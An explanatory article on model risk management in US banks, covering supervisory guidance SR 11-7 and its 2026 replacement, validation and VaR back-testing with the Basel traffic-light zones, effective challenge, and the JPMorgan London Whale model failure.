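# Model risk management in banks: independent validation, growing model inventories and the oversight of automatically produced AI models

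## What is model risk, and how do US supervisors oversee it?

Model risk management is the work a bank does to find errors in its quantitative models, limit the harm from those errors, and track which models it uses for what. Large banks rely on these models to decide who gets a loan, value derivatives, calculate how much capital to hold against losses, and prepare reports for investors and regulators. A mistake in a single model can affect thousands of decisions before anyone notices it.

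Three federal agencies supervise model risk management at banks in the United States. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) oversees national banks. The Federal Reserve oversees bank holding companies and the state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) oversees state-chartered banks that have not. For fifteen years, the main guide to what these supervisors expected was SR 11-7, named after its number in the Federal Reserve's series of Supervision and Regulation letters. The agencies replaced it with new guidance, SR 26-2, on 17 April 2026. But banks built much of their present practice under SR 11-7, so its definitions are the place to start.

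### What counts as a model

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), attached to SR 11-7, defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into estimates. It divided every model into three parts: an input component that delivers data and assumptions, a processing component that turns them into estimates, and a reporting component that puts the estimates into a form a business can use. This division came from the OCC's *Model Validation* (2000), a bulletin to national banks, which explained that a reviewer has to check all three parts because an error in any one can make the result meaningless.

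A bank might use a credit score, for example, to rank credit card applicants by how likely they are to stop paying. The inputs are facts about each applicant, such as missed payments and current debts, and some assumptions, chiefly that future borrowers will behave much as past borrowers did. The processing part is a formula that statisticians have fitted to the records of past borrowers. It weights the facts and combines them into a probability, say 4 per cent, that the applicant will default within two years. The reporting part converts that probability into a score and shows it to a loan officer, perhaps with a cut-off below which the bank turns applicants down.

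The definition covered quantitative methods even when their inputs were partly or wholly expert judgment, provided that the output was a number. The FDIC's *Adoption of Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2017) explained that the definition excluded simple arithmetic, though the agency still wanted banks to keep such tools under reasonable control. The Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems* (2021) gave more examples, drawn from software for spotting money laundering. A report that merely lists every cash transaction above a set value is probably not a model, but a system that monitors transactions in more elaborate ways may be one. No statute or regulation defines a model for this purpose, so the agencies left each bank to decide what counts as one, and that decision determines how much of the bank's software goes through model review.

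### Wrong models and misused models

Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. The harm may be a financial loss, a poor business decision or damage to the bank's reputation. The 2011 definition distinguishes wrong outputs from misused ones, and the two call for different kinds of checking.

The first source is error in the model itself, such as an unsuitable theory, a bad sample, a coding mistake or faulty data. An assumption can also be wrong, as in an example the OCC gave about mortgages. Homeowners tend to pay off their mortgages early when interest rates fall, because they can refinance, and the bank then loses interest it had counted on. A model that values mortgages must therefore assume how strongly borrowers respond to rate changes. The OCC advised banks to compare that assumption every month with what their borrowers did. If repayments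 swing more sharply than the model projects for several months in a row, the assumption is too optimistic and the values based on it are wrong. The OCC also counted statistical work by untrained people among the largest sources of model error.

The other source of model risk is misuse, which can happen even when a model works as designed. A bank might use the credit-card score described above to approve loans to small businesses, whose owners default for different reasons. It might also misuse a model without deciding to, by continuing to rely on it after the bank's customers have changed. People can also misread a model's output. The OCC observed that decision makers often mistake a model's estimate of risk for the worst that could happen to their bank. If a trading model correctly estimates the loss that the bank will exceed on one day in a hundred, a director who treats that figure as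 the maximum possible loss has misused it. Rechecking the formula would not reveal the misuse, so the reviewer has to find out who is using the model and for what, and keep checking after the bank has approved it.

In a 2000 bulletin, the OCC reported that it had seen several instances in which a bank seriously harmed its profits and reputation by relying on erroneous estimates or reading a model's results too broadly. It had seen many more in which a bank escaped large losses only by luck. The bulletin is evidence that examiners kept encountering the problem, but it gives little indication of the problem's size because it contains no names or amounts.

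The Federal Reserve and OCC expected model risk to grow with a model's complexity, the uncertainty of its inputs, the breadth of its use and the size of the decisions that depend on it. They also asked banks to look at models together. If a bank's credit score and its capital model both rely on the same unemployment forecast, an error in that forecast affects both, and a reviewer who examines each model separately may miss the connection. The agencies did not think a bank could remove model risk entirely, so they also expected it to use tools such as limits on where staff may use a model, performance monitoring and conservative adjustments to the model's output.

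### Who decides what

A trader or lender whose results look good has little reason to question the model behind them, and some have a reason to tamper with it. The OCC warned that a modest change in an assumption about future interest-rate volatility can shrink a bank's measured exposure, or hide a trading loss, in a way that senior managers will hardly notice. Banks therefore split responsibility for models among several roles. *Is Your Bank Ready for New Model Risk Guidance?* (Levonian, Kiritz and Ravitz, 2017) uses the industry's phrase for this arrangement, "three lines of defense", meaning the business that takes the risk, the staff who control it and the auditors who check on both. The Federal Reserve and OCC set out the following division in 2011, leaving banks some freedom in assigning the jobs.

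Developers choose the model's data, variables and method, then build and test it. They must also document it in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it works and where it fails. They do not decide whether it is good enough. In the agencies' view, reviewers should listen to developers but never rely on them alone.

The model owner is the business unit or person accountable for the model's use and performance. For the credit score, this might be the head of the card business. The owner decides what the business needs the model for and puts it into use, within bank policy. The owner must also report new and changed models promptly, give reviewers whatever they need, and make sure that any model in use has been validated and approved.

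Validators check whether the model performs as intended and where it fails. They are mainly people who neither built the model nor use it, and who have no stake in the outcome of the validation. Under SR 11-7, they were to have explicit authority to challenge developers and users and to take their findings to more senior people, as part of what the agencies called "effective challenge". If they found significant deficiencies, the bank was to keep the model out of use, or allow it only under very tight constraints, until the deficiencies were fixed. If they could not be fixed within the model's design, the bank was to reject the model.

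Risk-control staff, often including validators, manage this process. They could restrict a model's use or grant a temporary exception, for example by letting the card business use its new score before validation was complete. The agencies wanted such exceptions to have a deadline and limits on use. This power matters in practice because a business waiting for a model usually wants to start using it early.

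Internal audit assesses the bank's model risk management as a whole and does not repeat the validators' work. Auditors check whether validations happened on time, whether the bank's list of models is complete and accurate, and whether the validators have the skill and standing to report problems. They send their findings to the board or its delegate. An auditor who has helped to validate models should stay out of the overall assessment, because it would include their own work.

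The board of directors has final responsibility for model risk. It decides how much of that risk the bank will tolerate, and the board or its delegates approve the bank's policies and review them each year. The board can direct changes when the risk is too high. Senior managers do the daily work on the board's behalf. They assign staff, review the findings of validators and auditors, and make sure someone acts on them.

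A small bank may not have enough staff for all of this. The OCC allowed for that in 2000 by asking banks without the resources for an effective independent review to have senior management formally approve every model used for pricing or for compliance with risk limits. This is a weaker safeguard, because the approving manager may know much less about the model than the person who built it.

### What supervisory guidance is

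SR 11-7 was guidance, so a bank did not break the law merely by ignoring it. The Federal Reserve's *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021) distinguishes guidance from regulations, which implement acts of Congress and create binding obligations. An agency issues guidance to tell banks in advance how it means to use its discretion, and often to give examples of practices it considers safe.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations and legal reviews for Congress, examined SR 11-7 at the request of Senator Thom Tillis. It concluded in *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019) that SR 11-7 was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit their rules to Congress. That conclusion concerned the duty to submit and did not make SR 11-7 binding on banks. The agencies repeated in their 2021 statement on money-laundering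 systems that SR 11-7 lacked the force of law.

Yet banks took the guidance seriously because examiners review their practices and can issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal criticism that management has to address. SR 11-7 went to examiners as well as to banks. Its covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), was addressed to the head of supervision at each regional Reserve Bank and offered the text as an aid in assessing how well banks managed their models. The OCC wrote a booklet for its own examiners, *Model Risk Management*, as part of its handbook.

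Binding law also backed the guidance. Federal standards require banks to operate safely and soundly, and the capital rules for certain large banks explicitly require them to validate models. As early as 2000, the OCC had called the use of unvalidated models to manage a bank's risks "potentially an unsafe and unsound practice". An examiner who found a bank pricing loans with an untested model could therefore object that this endangered the bank, and cite SR 11-7 as a description of sound practice. *Agencies Review Supervisory Model Risk Management Guidance and BSA/AML Compliance*, a legal commentary published by Mondaq, applies the same reasoning to money-laundering controls. The law requires a bank's monitoring to be reasonably designed, and a regulator could easily decide that an untested system did not meet that standard.

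Banks disliked having guidance treated as an obligation. In September 2018 the agencies stated jointly that examiners would not criticise a bank for "violating" guidance. Two months later a petition on behalf of financial institutions asked them to make this a regulation, and to limit matters requiring attention to breaches of law and demonstrably unsafe practices. The agencies agreed to the first request and declined the second. Under the rule the Federal Reserve adopted in 2021, examiners could not base a criticism on non-compliance with guidance, but they could still cite guidance as an example of safe conduct and object to a poor practice before it became a violation. The agencies argued that objecting early was cheaper for everyone. Two public-interest groups opposed the rule, and one of them argued that banks would take it as permission to ignore guidance.

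The OCC (2021) adopted a parallel rule and said it did not change the agency's longstanding policy. That seems a fair description of the legal position. It is harder to tell whether examiners behaved differently afterwards, because their findings about individual banks are confidential.

### From 2000 to 2026

- 30 May 2000: the OCC issued Bulletin 2000-16 to national banks. It dealt mainly with validation, and already asked for independent review, comparison with other models and comparison of predictions with later events.
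- 4 April 2011: the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued SR 11-7, which the OCC numbered Bulletin 2011-12. They widened the subject from validation to the development, use and governance of models. The OCC extended the guidance to federal savings associations in January 2012, according to the OCC's *Sound Practices for Model Risk Management* (2011).
- 7 June 2017: the FDIC adopted the guidance for the banks it supervises, but generally not for those with less than $1 billion in assets unless their use of models was significant, complex or risky. It had already been applying the guidance to its larger banks for some time, as Levonian and colleagues noted.
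- 9 April 2021: the three agencies issued their statement on models used against money laundering. They told banks that they could apply the principles flexibly, for instance by making less material changes to a model without validating it again, so that they could keep up with criminals who change their methods.
- 17 April 2026: the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, which they expect to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) supersedes both SR 11-7 and the 2021 statement. In the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), issued as Bulletin 2026-13, the OCC also withdrew its examiners' booklet and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, and the FDIC rescinded its 2017 adoption in the FDIC's *Agencies Issue Revised Model Risk Guidance* (2026).

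## What happens when a bank validates a model?

Suppose a bank's bond traders want a new model to measure how much they could lose in a day. The bank would use it to limit the risks they take and to help calculate its capital. The model estimates value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a trading desk should exceed on only a set fraction of days. If the desk's one-day VaR at the 99 per cent level is $10 million, it should lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred. The model takes the desk's positions at the close of trading, estimates the profits and losses that the next day's price changes could produce, and finds the loss that only 1 per cent of those outcomes exceed.

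Under SR 11-7, a bank was to begin developing a model by clearly stating its purpose. A validator would later judge the model against that statement. A model good enough to set limits for one desk might be too crude to determine the whole bank's capital. The OCC also told its examiners to ask whether managers had assessed a new model's risks before choosing it, and whether it would work with the bank's older computer systems. The bank was to enter the model in its inventory, the firm-wide record of its models, while developers were still building it.

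The Federal Reserve and OCC divided validation into three elements. Validators assess a model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design, assumptions and data suit its purpose. Ongoing monitoring checks that the model still works as intended once the bank is using it. Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what actually happened.

### Checking the design

The validator starts with the developers' evidence for their choices. In the VaR example, the developers may have used the past two years of trading to estimate how much bond prices move. If both years were calm, the estimate will be too low for a turbulent market, so the validator asks why they chose that period and how much VaR rises if they include a crisis. The Federal Reserve and OCC considered validation especially important in good times, when estimates of loss tend to become too optimistic. The developers may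 also have lacked daily prices for bonds that rarely trade, and used the prices of similar bonds instead. They were supposed to identify and justify each substitute, so that a validator could check whether the two bonds' prices move together.

The validator also runs tests that the developers did not, such as a comparison with a different method. The developers may have assumed that price changes follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which very large moves are rare. The validator could instead apply the actual daily price changes from the past ten years to the desk's current positions and find the loss at the same percentile. If this method gives $14 million and the new model gives $10 million, someone has to explain the gap. The bell curve may understate large losses, or the ten years may include market conditions that no longer apply.

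In sensitivity analysis, validators change an input slightly and measure how far the output moves. For a simple bond portfolio, raising the assumed size of all price movements by 1 per cent should raise VaR by about 1 per cent. If VaR jumps by 20 per cent, the model is unstable or the code contains a mistake. Validators then change several inputs together, because a model may correctly handle a rise in interest rates or a fall in corporate bond prices alone but combine the two badly.

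Stress testing a model means feeding it extreme values to find out where it stops working. Some interest-rate formulas, for instance, take the logarithm of the rate, which is undefined when the rate is zero or negative. A bank could use such a formula for years without trouble until rates reach zero and it fails. If the validator finds this first, the bank can restrict the model to positive rates or choose another formula.

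These tests still leave much to judgment. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned that statistical tests often cannot clearly reject a false hypothesis or confirm a true one from the data available, and they told banks to use several. They were also wary of developers who defend a doubtful model by calling it conservative. A developer might report the loss at the 99.5th percentile instead of the 99th to be safe, but if the whole distribution is wrong, the more extreme figure may still be too low. The regulators therefore told banks to define and measure any conservatism they claimed.

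### Deciding whether the bank may use the model

The validator's report sets out the model's purpose, the parts reviewed, the main limitations and any changes or controls the model needs. If the model is adequate for its stated purpose, the bank approves it. Before the desk relies on it, staff test the data feeds and run the model alongside the existing system.

A model is often good enough for some uses but poor for others, and the bank can approve it with limits. It might let the bond desk use the new VaR model for government bonds but not for options, whose values change in more complicated ways. Such limits are compensating controls, measures that let a bank use a model despite weaknesses that are known or not yet checked. The Federal Reserve also counted reliance on other models as a compensating control.

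An overlay is a judgment-based adjustment to a model's inputs or outputs. If the validator thinks the model misses about $2 million of risk from rarely traded bonds, the bank can add $2 million to each day's VaR. The OCC wanted banks to report results with and without the overlay, and to test the overlay against later events. Otherwise a rough correction can stay in place for years while nobody repairs the model.

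The bank has to reject some models outright. For example, if a desk mostly trades options, a VaR model that cannot represent options would need a new design.

Banks also use some models before validation is complete, sometimes because the data for a proper test do not exist yet. If the desk starts trading a new kind of bond, it has no past results to compare with the model's forecasts. Under SR 11-7, the bank had to document what it could not check, tell users and senior managers, and reduce the risk with compensating controls. It might cap the desk's holdings of the new bond at $50 million and compare VaR with actual losses every week.

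In other cases the data exist but the validators have not finished, and the business would need a temporary exception from risk-control staff to use the model. The OCC's handbook also described provisional approvals by senior managers or the board. The Federal Reserve's SR 26-2 still allows for early use, giving urgent business need as a reason to use a model before validation is complete, with suitable controls.

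The deadline on an exception protects the bank only if someone withdraws the model when the deadline passes. The business will usually ask for an extension, and by then it may rely on the model for its daily work. To notice this, the board needs to know how many exceptions are open. The OCC suggested reporting models with temporary exemptions or provisional approvals, models with overdue validations, and models in use without validation. This list suggests that examiners did not regard such cases as rare, though the handbook gives no figures.

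### Monitoring the model in use

Monitoring begins when the desk first uses the model for real decisions. It includes process verification, which means checking that the right data go in, the calculation runs correctly and the reports are accurate. Errors in any of these can make the results wrong even if the model is well designed. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, gives two examples in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). An overseas office may report its positions incorrectly, so that the model calculates the risk of a portfolio the bank does not hold. Or the computer may divide by 250 instead of 225, which makes its estimates of market movements wrong every day.

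To prevent such mistakes, the Federal Reserve and OCC wanted banks to let only approved people change a model's code and to log every change. They warned that spreadsheets and small databases that users build themselves are particularly prone to error.

Benchmarking compares the model with another model or an outside source of data. For derivatives, banks often have a second pricing model that is more accurate but too slow to run every day. They can run it once a week on a sample of positions and investigate any large differences. A difference does not prove that the daily model is wrong, because the benchmark is also an estimate. The two models can also agree closely and both be wrong. If developers fitted both to the same two calm years, for example, both will underestimate losses in a crisis.

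Monitoring should also cover overrides, the cases where people ignore or change a model's output. For example, an applicant's score may be too low for a credit card, and a loan officer may still approve it because the applicant has just inherited money. One such case means little, but if officers override 15 per cent of the score's refusals and those customers repay as well as everyone else, the officers are probably using relevant information that the score leaves out. The Federal Reserve and OCC treated a high rate of overrides, or overrides that consistently improved results, as a sign that a model needed revision. However, when an officer turns down someone the score would have accepted, the bank never finds out whether that person would have repaid.

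### Testing forecasts against results

The right form of outcomes analysis depends on what the model is for. A bank that uses a credit score to rank applicants should check whether those with low scores default more often than those with high scores. For a VaR model, it should check whether losses exceed the forecast as often as the model's confidence level implies.

Back-testing compares a model's forecasts with actual results from a period that developers did not use to build the model. The forecast and the result must cover the same length of time, so the bank compares a one-day value-at-risk (VaR) with one day's profit or loss. A day on which the loss is larger than VaR is an exception. Under the Basel Committee's 1996 test, banks count the exceptions every quarter over the most recent twelve months, about 250 trading days. An accurate 99 per cent VaR model should have 2.5 exceptions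 in that time on average, but the number will vary by chance from year to year.

The binomial formula gives the probability of each count. Let *n* be the number of days and *p* the probability of an exception on any one day. If each day's result is independent of the others, the probability of exactly *k* exceptions is:

P(X = k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of *n*. For the chance that an accurate model has exactly five exceptions, *n* is 250, *p* is 0.01 and *k* is 5. There are about 7.8 billion ways to choose five days out of 250. The chance of exceptions on one particular set of five days and no others is 0.01^5 × 0.99^245, or about 8.5 in a trillion. Multiplying the two gives 6.7 per cent. Adding the chances of six exceptions, seven and so on gives an accurate model a 10.8 per cent chance of producing five or more exceptions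 in a year through bad luck alone. Its chance of ten or more is about 0.03 per cent.

Now suppose the model is wrong, and its VaR covers losses on only 98 per cent of days. The desk will have exceptions twice as often as it should, five a year on average. Yet in 43.9 per cent of years it will have four or fewer, too few to raise much suspicion about the model.

The Basel Committee concluded that no single cut-off could reliably separate good models from bad ones, so it set up three zones. Zero to four exceptions put a model in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone, and ten or more in the red zone. This table uses the committee's probabilities to show how often models of different quality fall in each zone.

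| Share of days the model really covers | Average exceptions in 250 days | Green (0–4) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 10 | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

In the green zone, supervisors normally do nothing. In the yellow zone, they presume that the bank should hold more capital unless it can show that its model is sound. In 1996 the capital requirement was based on a multiple of the model's risk figure, normally three. Five exceptions raised the multiple to 3.4 and nine raised it to 3.85. In the red zone, it rose to four almost automatically.

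The first increase in the multiple comes from a rough calculation. Five exceptions in 250 days imply 98 per cent coverage, and on a bell curve the 99th percentile is about 1.14 times as far from the mean as the 98th. Multiplying three by 1.14 gives roughly 3.4. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, which now applies, has the same zone boundaries, but the yellow zone is now called amber and the multiple ranges from 1.5 to 2.

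### What a back-test can miss

A year in the green zone is weak evidence that a model is accurate. An accurate model stays in that zone about twice as often as one that covers only 98 per cent of days, so a validator who already doubted the model should still have doubts. Moving the cut-off does not help much. If supervisors rejected models only at seven or more exceptions, they would wrongly reject an accurate model 1.4 per cent of the time but accept the model with 98 per cent coverage 76.4 per cent of the time.

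These small differences in coverage can involve a lot of money. If daily profits and losses follow a bell curve, a model that covers 97 per cent of days instead of 99 produces a VaR about a fifth too low, or roughly $8 million where the right figure is $10 million. More data would make the two coverage rates easier to tell apart, but the desk would be using the model while the bank waited.

The count also leaves out the size and timing of losses. A loss of $10.1 million and a loss of $60 million each count as one exception to a $10 million VaR. Four exceptions in a week count the same as four spread over a year, though the cluster suggests that the model reacts too slowly when markets become volatile. The Federal Reserve and OCC asked banks to look for such clusters and to check the forecasts at other percentiles. Checking other percentiles can also reveal a model that is far too cautious,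 such as one that reports a VaR of $1 billion every day. That model would never have an exception, so the Basel test would place it in the green zone.

Even the definition of a loss affects the result. The model assumes that the desk keeps its positions unchanged through the next day, but traders buy and sell all day and earn fees. Those trades can cause an exception that has nothing to do with the forecast, and the fees can offset a loss that would otherwise have counted as one. The Basel Committee therefore requires banks to test against both actual results and the hypothetical results of leaving positions unchanged, and uses whichever count of exceptions is higher.

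When exceptions occur, the bank has to find out why. It can repeat the test for each trading unit to locate the problem. A data error needs immediate repair, and a model that groups bonds with very different maturities may need more detail. A sudden change in the market is harder to judge, because it can produce many exceptions in a few days from a model that had worked well until then. The Basel Committee accepted that such a change could excuse even a red-zone result, but only in extraordinary circumstances.

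Banks have far fewer results to test other models against. If a loan model forecasts defaults over two years, the bank must wait two years for the first full result. The Federal Reserve and OCC asked for early warning measures in the meantime, which for this model might include the share of borrowers who miss one of their first payments. Back-testing may be impossible for many models that look for money laundering, as the OCC acknowledged, because nobody knows how much suspicious activity took place. When results are late or unknowable, the bank has to rely more on its review of the design and on limits to the model's use.

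### Annual review, changes and retirement

SR 11-7 called for a review of every model at least once a year, though not necessarily a full validation. The reviewer might look at the VaR model's exceptions, overlays and recent changes, and conclude that the last validation still held. If the desk had started trading options since then, the reviewer would ask for new tests. The Federal Reserve and OCC also considered it good practice to repeat the full validation at a fixed interval, and banks usually set shorter intervals for riskier models. SR 26-2 sets no annual minimum and lets the timing vary with the model.

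A bank had to validate a material change before putting it into use. Adding last month's prices to the VaR model's history would normally be routine maintenance. Replacing the bell curve with another distribution would change the model's technique, so validators would have to examine the new assumption. Material changes are harder to distinguish from routine maintenance in machine-learning models that retrain themselves on new data.

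To test whether a change improves a model, a bank can run the old and new versions side by side and compare both sets of estimates with actual outcomes, a method called parallel outcomes analysis. Suppose the old VaR model has seven exceptions over 250 days and the new one has three. This favours the new version, unless it has fewer exceptions only because it estimates larger losses every day. SR 11-7 advised that if the new version did no better than the old, the bank should change it further, or even redesign it completely, before switching.

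Eventually the bank will retire the model, perhaps because its results keep falling outside the acceptable range or because the desk has stopped trading the product. The OCC wanted banks to have standards for deciding when to retire a model and to keep recently retired models in the inventory. A bank may need one again at short notice. JPMorgan went back to its previous VaR model in early May 2012 after finding errors in how it had implemented the new one, according to the bank's *CIO Task Force Update*. The OCC noted that banks could also use a benchmark model temporarily while they fixed the main one.

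### Models whose code the bank cannot see

Many banks buy models from outside companies, which often keep the code secret to protect their business. SR 11-7 applied the same principles to these models, but the bank had to gather its evidence differently, by asking the vendor for an explanation of the design, test results and a clear account of where the model might not work. The bank also needed to know what data the vendor had used, because a model of loan defaults built on borrowers across the country may work badly for a bank that lends mostly to farmers.

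The bank was then to validate its own use of the product. A validator who lacks the code can still feed the model chosen inputs and study the outputs. For a VaR model, they might start with a portfolio containing a single government bond, whose risk they can calculate by hand, and then add more complicated positions one at a time. They can compare the results with another model's and, once the bank is using the product, with the bank's own losses. If the bank has changed the vendor's settings to suit its business, it should document and justify the changes.

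These tests can expose a faulty model, but they cover only the inputs that someone thinks to try. If a formula fails when interest rates turn negative, a validator who can read the code might notice the fault there, while one who cannot will find it only by testing a negative rate. The bank also depends on the vendor to keep monitoring the product and to disclose problems as they appear. The Federal Reserve and OCC therefore advised banks to keep as much knowledge of the model in-house as possible, and to have a plan in case the vendor stopped supporting it or went out of business.

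## What makes a challenge to a model effective?

A bank can have a validation report for every model and still rely on bad models if the reviewers missed faults or nobody acted on their findings. In SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and OCC therefore called for banks to subject models to "effective challenge", which they defined as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. They said effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence.

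### Incentives, competence and influence

A developer who has spent six months on a model will be reluctant to look for reasons to discard it, and a trader whose limits depend on it may hope that it passes. Separating reviewers from both removes those motives, but it doesn't give reviewers a reason to be thorough. Approving a model is quicker than contesting it and causes less conflict. The regulators therefore suggested that banks tie validators' pay and performance ratings to the quality of their reviews, and encourage staff to question decisions. Paying validators for each model they approved would encourage quick approvals, even if the validators were independent of the developers.

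Competence means knowing the business as well as the mathematics. A statistician who has never worked with bond traders may confirm that a formula is correct but miss that the desk could not sell its bonds at the prices the formula assumes. A former trader with weak mathematics may notice the unrealistic prices but be unable to check the formula. Reviewers who lack either kind of knowledge tend to rely on the developer's explanations, because the developer usually knows the model best.

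After a reviewer finds a fault, the outcome depends on the reviewer's influence. A business that wants its model will often appeal to someone more senior, who must then decide whether to back the reviewer. The Federal Reserve and OCC say this influence comes from explicit authority, standing within the bank and support from higher management. A reviewer who keeps losing such appeals may stop raising objections, and the reports will then list fewer faults even though the models have not improved.

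### Why separate reporting lines are not enough

The regulators wanted validators to be independent so that they would have the right incentives when reviewing models. Separate reporting lines could help, but banks were to judge independence "by actions and outcomes".

Reporting lines do not always show who can test a model effectively. A validator who reports to the chief risk officer may still hope for a job on the trading desk, or defer to a developer with a big reputation. Developers are sometimes the best people to run a test, for instance one that needs a complicated simulation they have already built. The Federal Reserve and OCC allowed this if an independent person reviewed the work critically and did further checks. They proposed to judge the process by how clear and complete its documents were, which problems reviewers found, and what managers did about them. This standard is harder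 to apply than a rule about reporting lines, because an examiner can check an organisation chart in minutes but has to read many reviews to learn whether reviewers challenge developers.

The regulators also thought challenge from a model's users could be healthy, because a manager who dislikes a result may force developers to justify their assumptions. But users have little reason to object if the model barely affects their own results, or if changing it would be expensive or hurt their business. They concentrate on the parts that affect their measured performance or pay, and seldom contest a result that favours them.

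Suppose a bond desk's VaR limit and true VaR are both $10 million. If an error makes the model report $13 million, the desk has to sell positions, and its traders will probably look for the mistake within days. If the error makes the model report $7 million, they can take more risk and have no reason to look. When users are the only critics, they will correct the errors that overstate risk and leave the ones that understate it. The Federal Reserve and OCC therefore told banks to seek criticism from outside the business that uses the model.

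### Measuring influence

The Federal Reserve and OCC proposed, as evidence of influence, a pattern of actual cases in which a bank had appropriately changed a model, or its use, because of validation. Such a record is harder to fake than a job title, but counting the cases can still mislead, because validators can fill the record with small corrections to wording that nobody resists. A short record may mean that validators have no power, or that developers expect a tough review and fix problems before submitting a model. Someone has to read the cases and check whether any of the changes made the business give up something it wanted.

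Banks could also track how many models their validators reject, though the number is hard to interpret on its own. If validators reject 2 out of 200 models in a year, the developers may be very good, or the validators may be unable to refuse. If they reject 30, they may be strict, or the developers may be submitting rough drafts and relying on them to find the faults. Setting a target would make the number even less useful, because validators could meet it by rejecting minor models that nobody will defend.

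The severity of findings has a similar weakness as a measure, since validators usually grade their own findings. If a "high" finding blocks a model and a "medium" one does not, the business will press for "medium". A fall in severe findings could therefore reflect either better models or more lenient grading. Having an outsider regrade a sample would help distinguish the two.

The age of open findings shows whether managers fix the problems validators find. A serious finding that stays open for two years suggests that nobody can force managers to fix it. But managers can make this figure look better by extending deadlines, or by closing a finding once someone promises to fix it. A finding without a deadline never becomes overdue, as happened at JPMorgan in 2012.

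### The London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office managed about $350 billion of excess deposits. One of its portfolios traded credit derivatives, which work somewhat like insurance against companies defaulting on their debts. The office's London traders built positions so large that they disturbed world credit markets, and the trades became known as the "London Whale". The trades lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012, after SR 11-7 had come into force in April 2011.

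A task force of JPMorgan's managers published its account of the London Whale trades in January 2013. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) followed in March. It drew on the task force's findings, nearly 90,000 documents and more than 25 interviews, though several former employees in London declined to talk. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, mocked the bank's report for reaching the same view of the chief executive's responsibility as the chief executive had. This agreement is a good reason to discount what the bank's report says about senior managers. Its criticisms of the bank's own model review are more credible, because the bank had nothing to gain by inventing them.

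#### Who built the model, and for whom

In 2011 JPMorgan told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, a risk-adjusted total that helps determine how much capital a bank must hold. The most direct way was to shrink the portfolio. In December Javier Martin-Artajo, who oversaw its trading, proposed cutting the total by $13 billion, including $7 billion through changes to models. A new VaR model would contribute $0.5 billion.

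Martin-Artajo had already asked Patrick Hagan, an analyst who reported to him and worked with the traders, to build a VaR model. Hagan had never designed one. He adapted another model he was working on and finished in about two months. He told the subcommittee he was under "a lot of pressure" from Martin-Artajo. The bank's risk division normally developed such models or oversaw their development. JPMorgan said it was somewhat unusual for a business to design its own, but not against policy.

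The traders thought the old model exaggerated their risk, and had some evidence. It estimated VaR at roughly the 95 per cent level, so losses should have exceeded the estimate on 12 or 13 days a year. Hagan said they had not done so once in the previous year. If daily results are independent, the probability of this happening over 250 trading days with an accurate model is 0.95^250, or about 3 in a million. Real trading days are not fully independent, but the old model was probably too cautious for that year's markets. This was a reason to replace it, though it could not show that the new model was right.

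#### How the model won approval

On 16 January 2012 the office exceeded its VaR limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million, where it stayed for four days. In emails that week, the office's risk managers presented the new model as the main remedy and predicted that it would cut the office's VaR by 44 per cent. On 23 January Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and John Hogan, the chief risk officer, approved an increase in the bank's limit to $140 million until 31 January, by which time staff expected the new model to be in use. The same day Martin-Artajo told Hagan to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation".

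The Model Review Group, part of the bank's risk division, found mathematical and operational problems. It noted that staff ran the calculation manually on spreadsheets, and called this "error prone". It asked for a plan to fix each problem, with a completion date. Nobody set the dates, and the office never completed the plans. The group approved the model anyway on 30 January.

JPMorgan normally ran a new model alongside the old one for several months. This time, according to the task force, the reviewers did only limited back-testing because the office lacked the data for more, and they did not compare the two models' results.

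#### What was wrong with it

Hagan ran the model himself after the bank approved it. He told the subcommittee that he never received enough money for a database to supply the trading data automatically, so he entered the data into several spreadsheets every day, which often took hours. The task force found that the model contained a component the reviewers had never tested or approved. It also found calculation errors, one of which probably halved the volatility the model used.

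Forensic Legibility, an unsigned website, describes that error as a spreadsheet formula that divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. The sum is twice the average, so the result is half what it should be. If a price moves from 100 to 110, dividing the change by the average, 105, gives 9.5 per cent, while dividing it by the sum, 210, gives 4.8 per cent. A model that halves every price movement will report far too little risk.

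The first-quarter figures in the table below come from GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR*, which criticised JPMorgan for not disclosing the change of model when it first announced its results. The others come from the Senate investigation.

| Office's VaR in 2012 | New model | Old model |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | $66 million | $132 million |
| First quarter | $67 million | $129 million |
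| 6 April | $68 million | $192 million |

The new model halved reported risk on its first day. Over the first three months of the year, the portfolio's net notional value, the amount of debt its contracts covered after offsetting positions, grew from $51 billion to $157 billion. Between the dates in the table, the old model's VaR rose by 45 per cent, but the new model's rose by only 3 per cent. Staff had recommended lowering the office's limit to $70 million to match the new model, but the bank left it at $95 million.

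On 10 May 2012, JPMorgan disclosed a loss of about $2 billion, according to a 2013 order by the SEC, the federal securities regulator. The bank returned to its old VaR model that month, but the losses kept growing.

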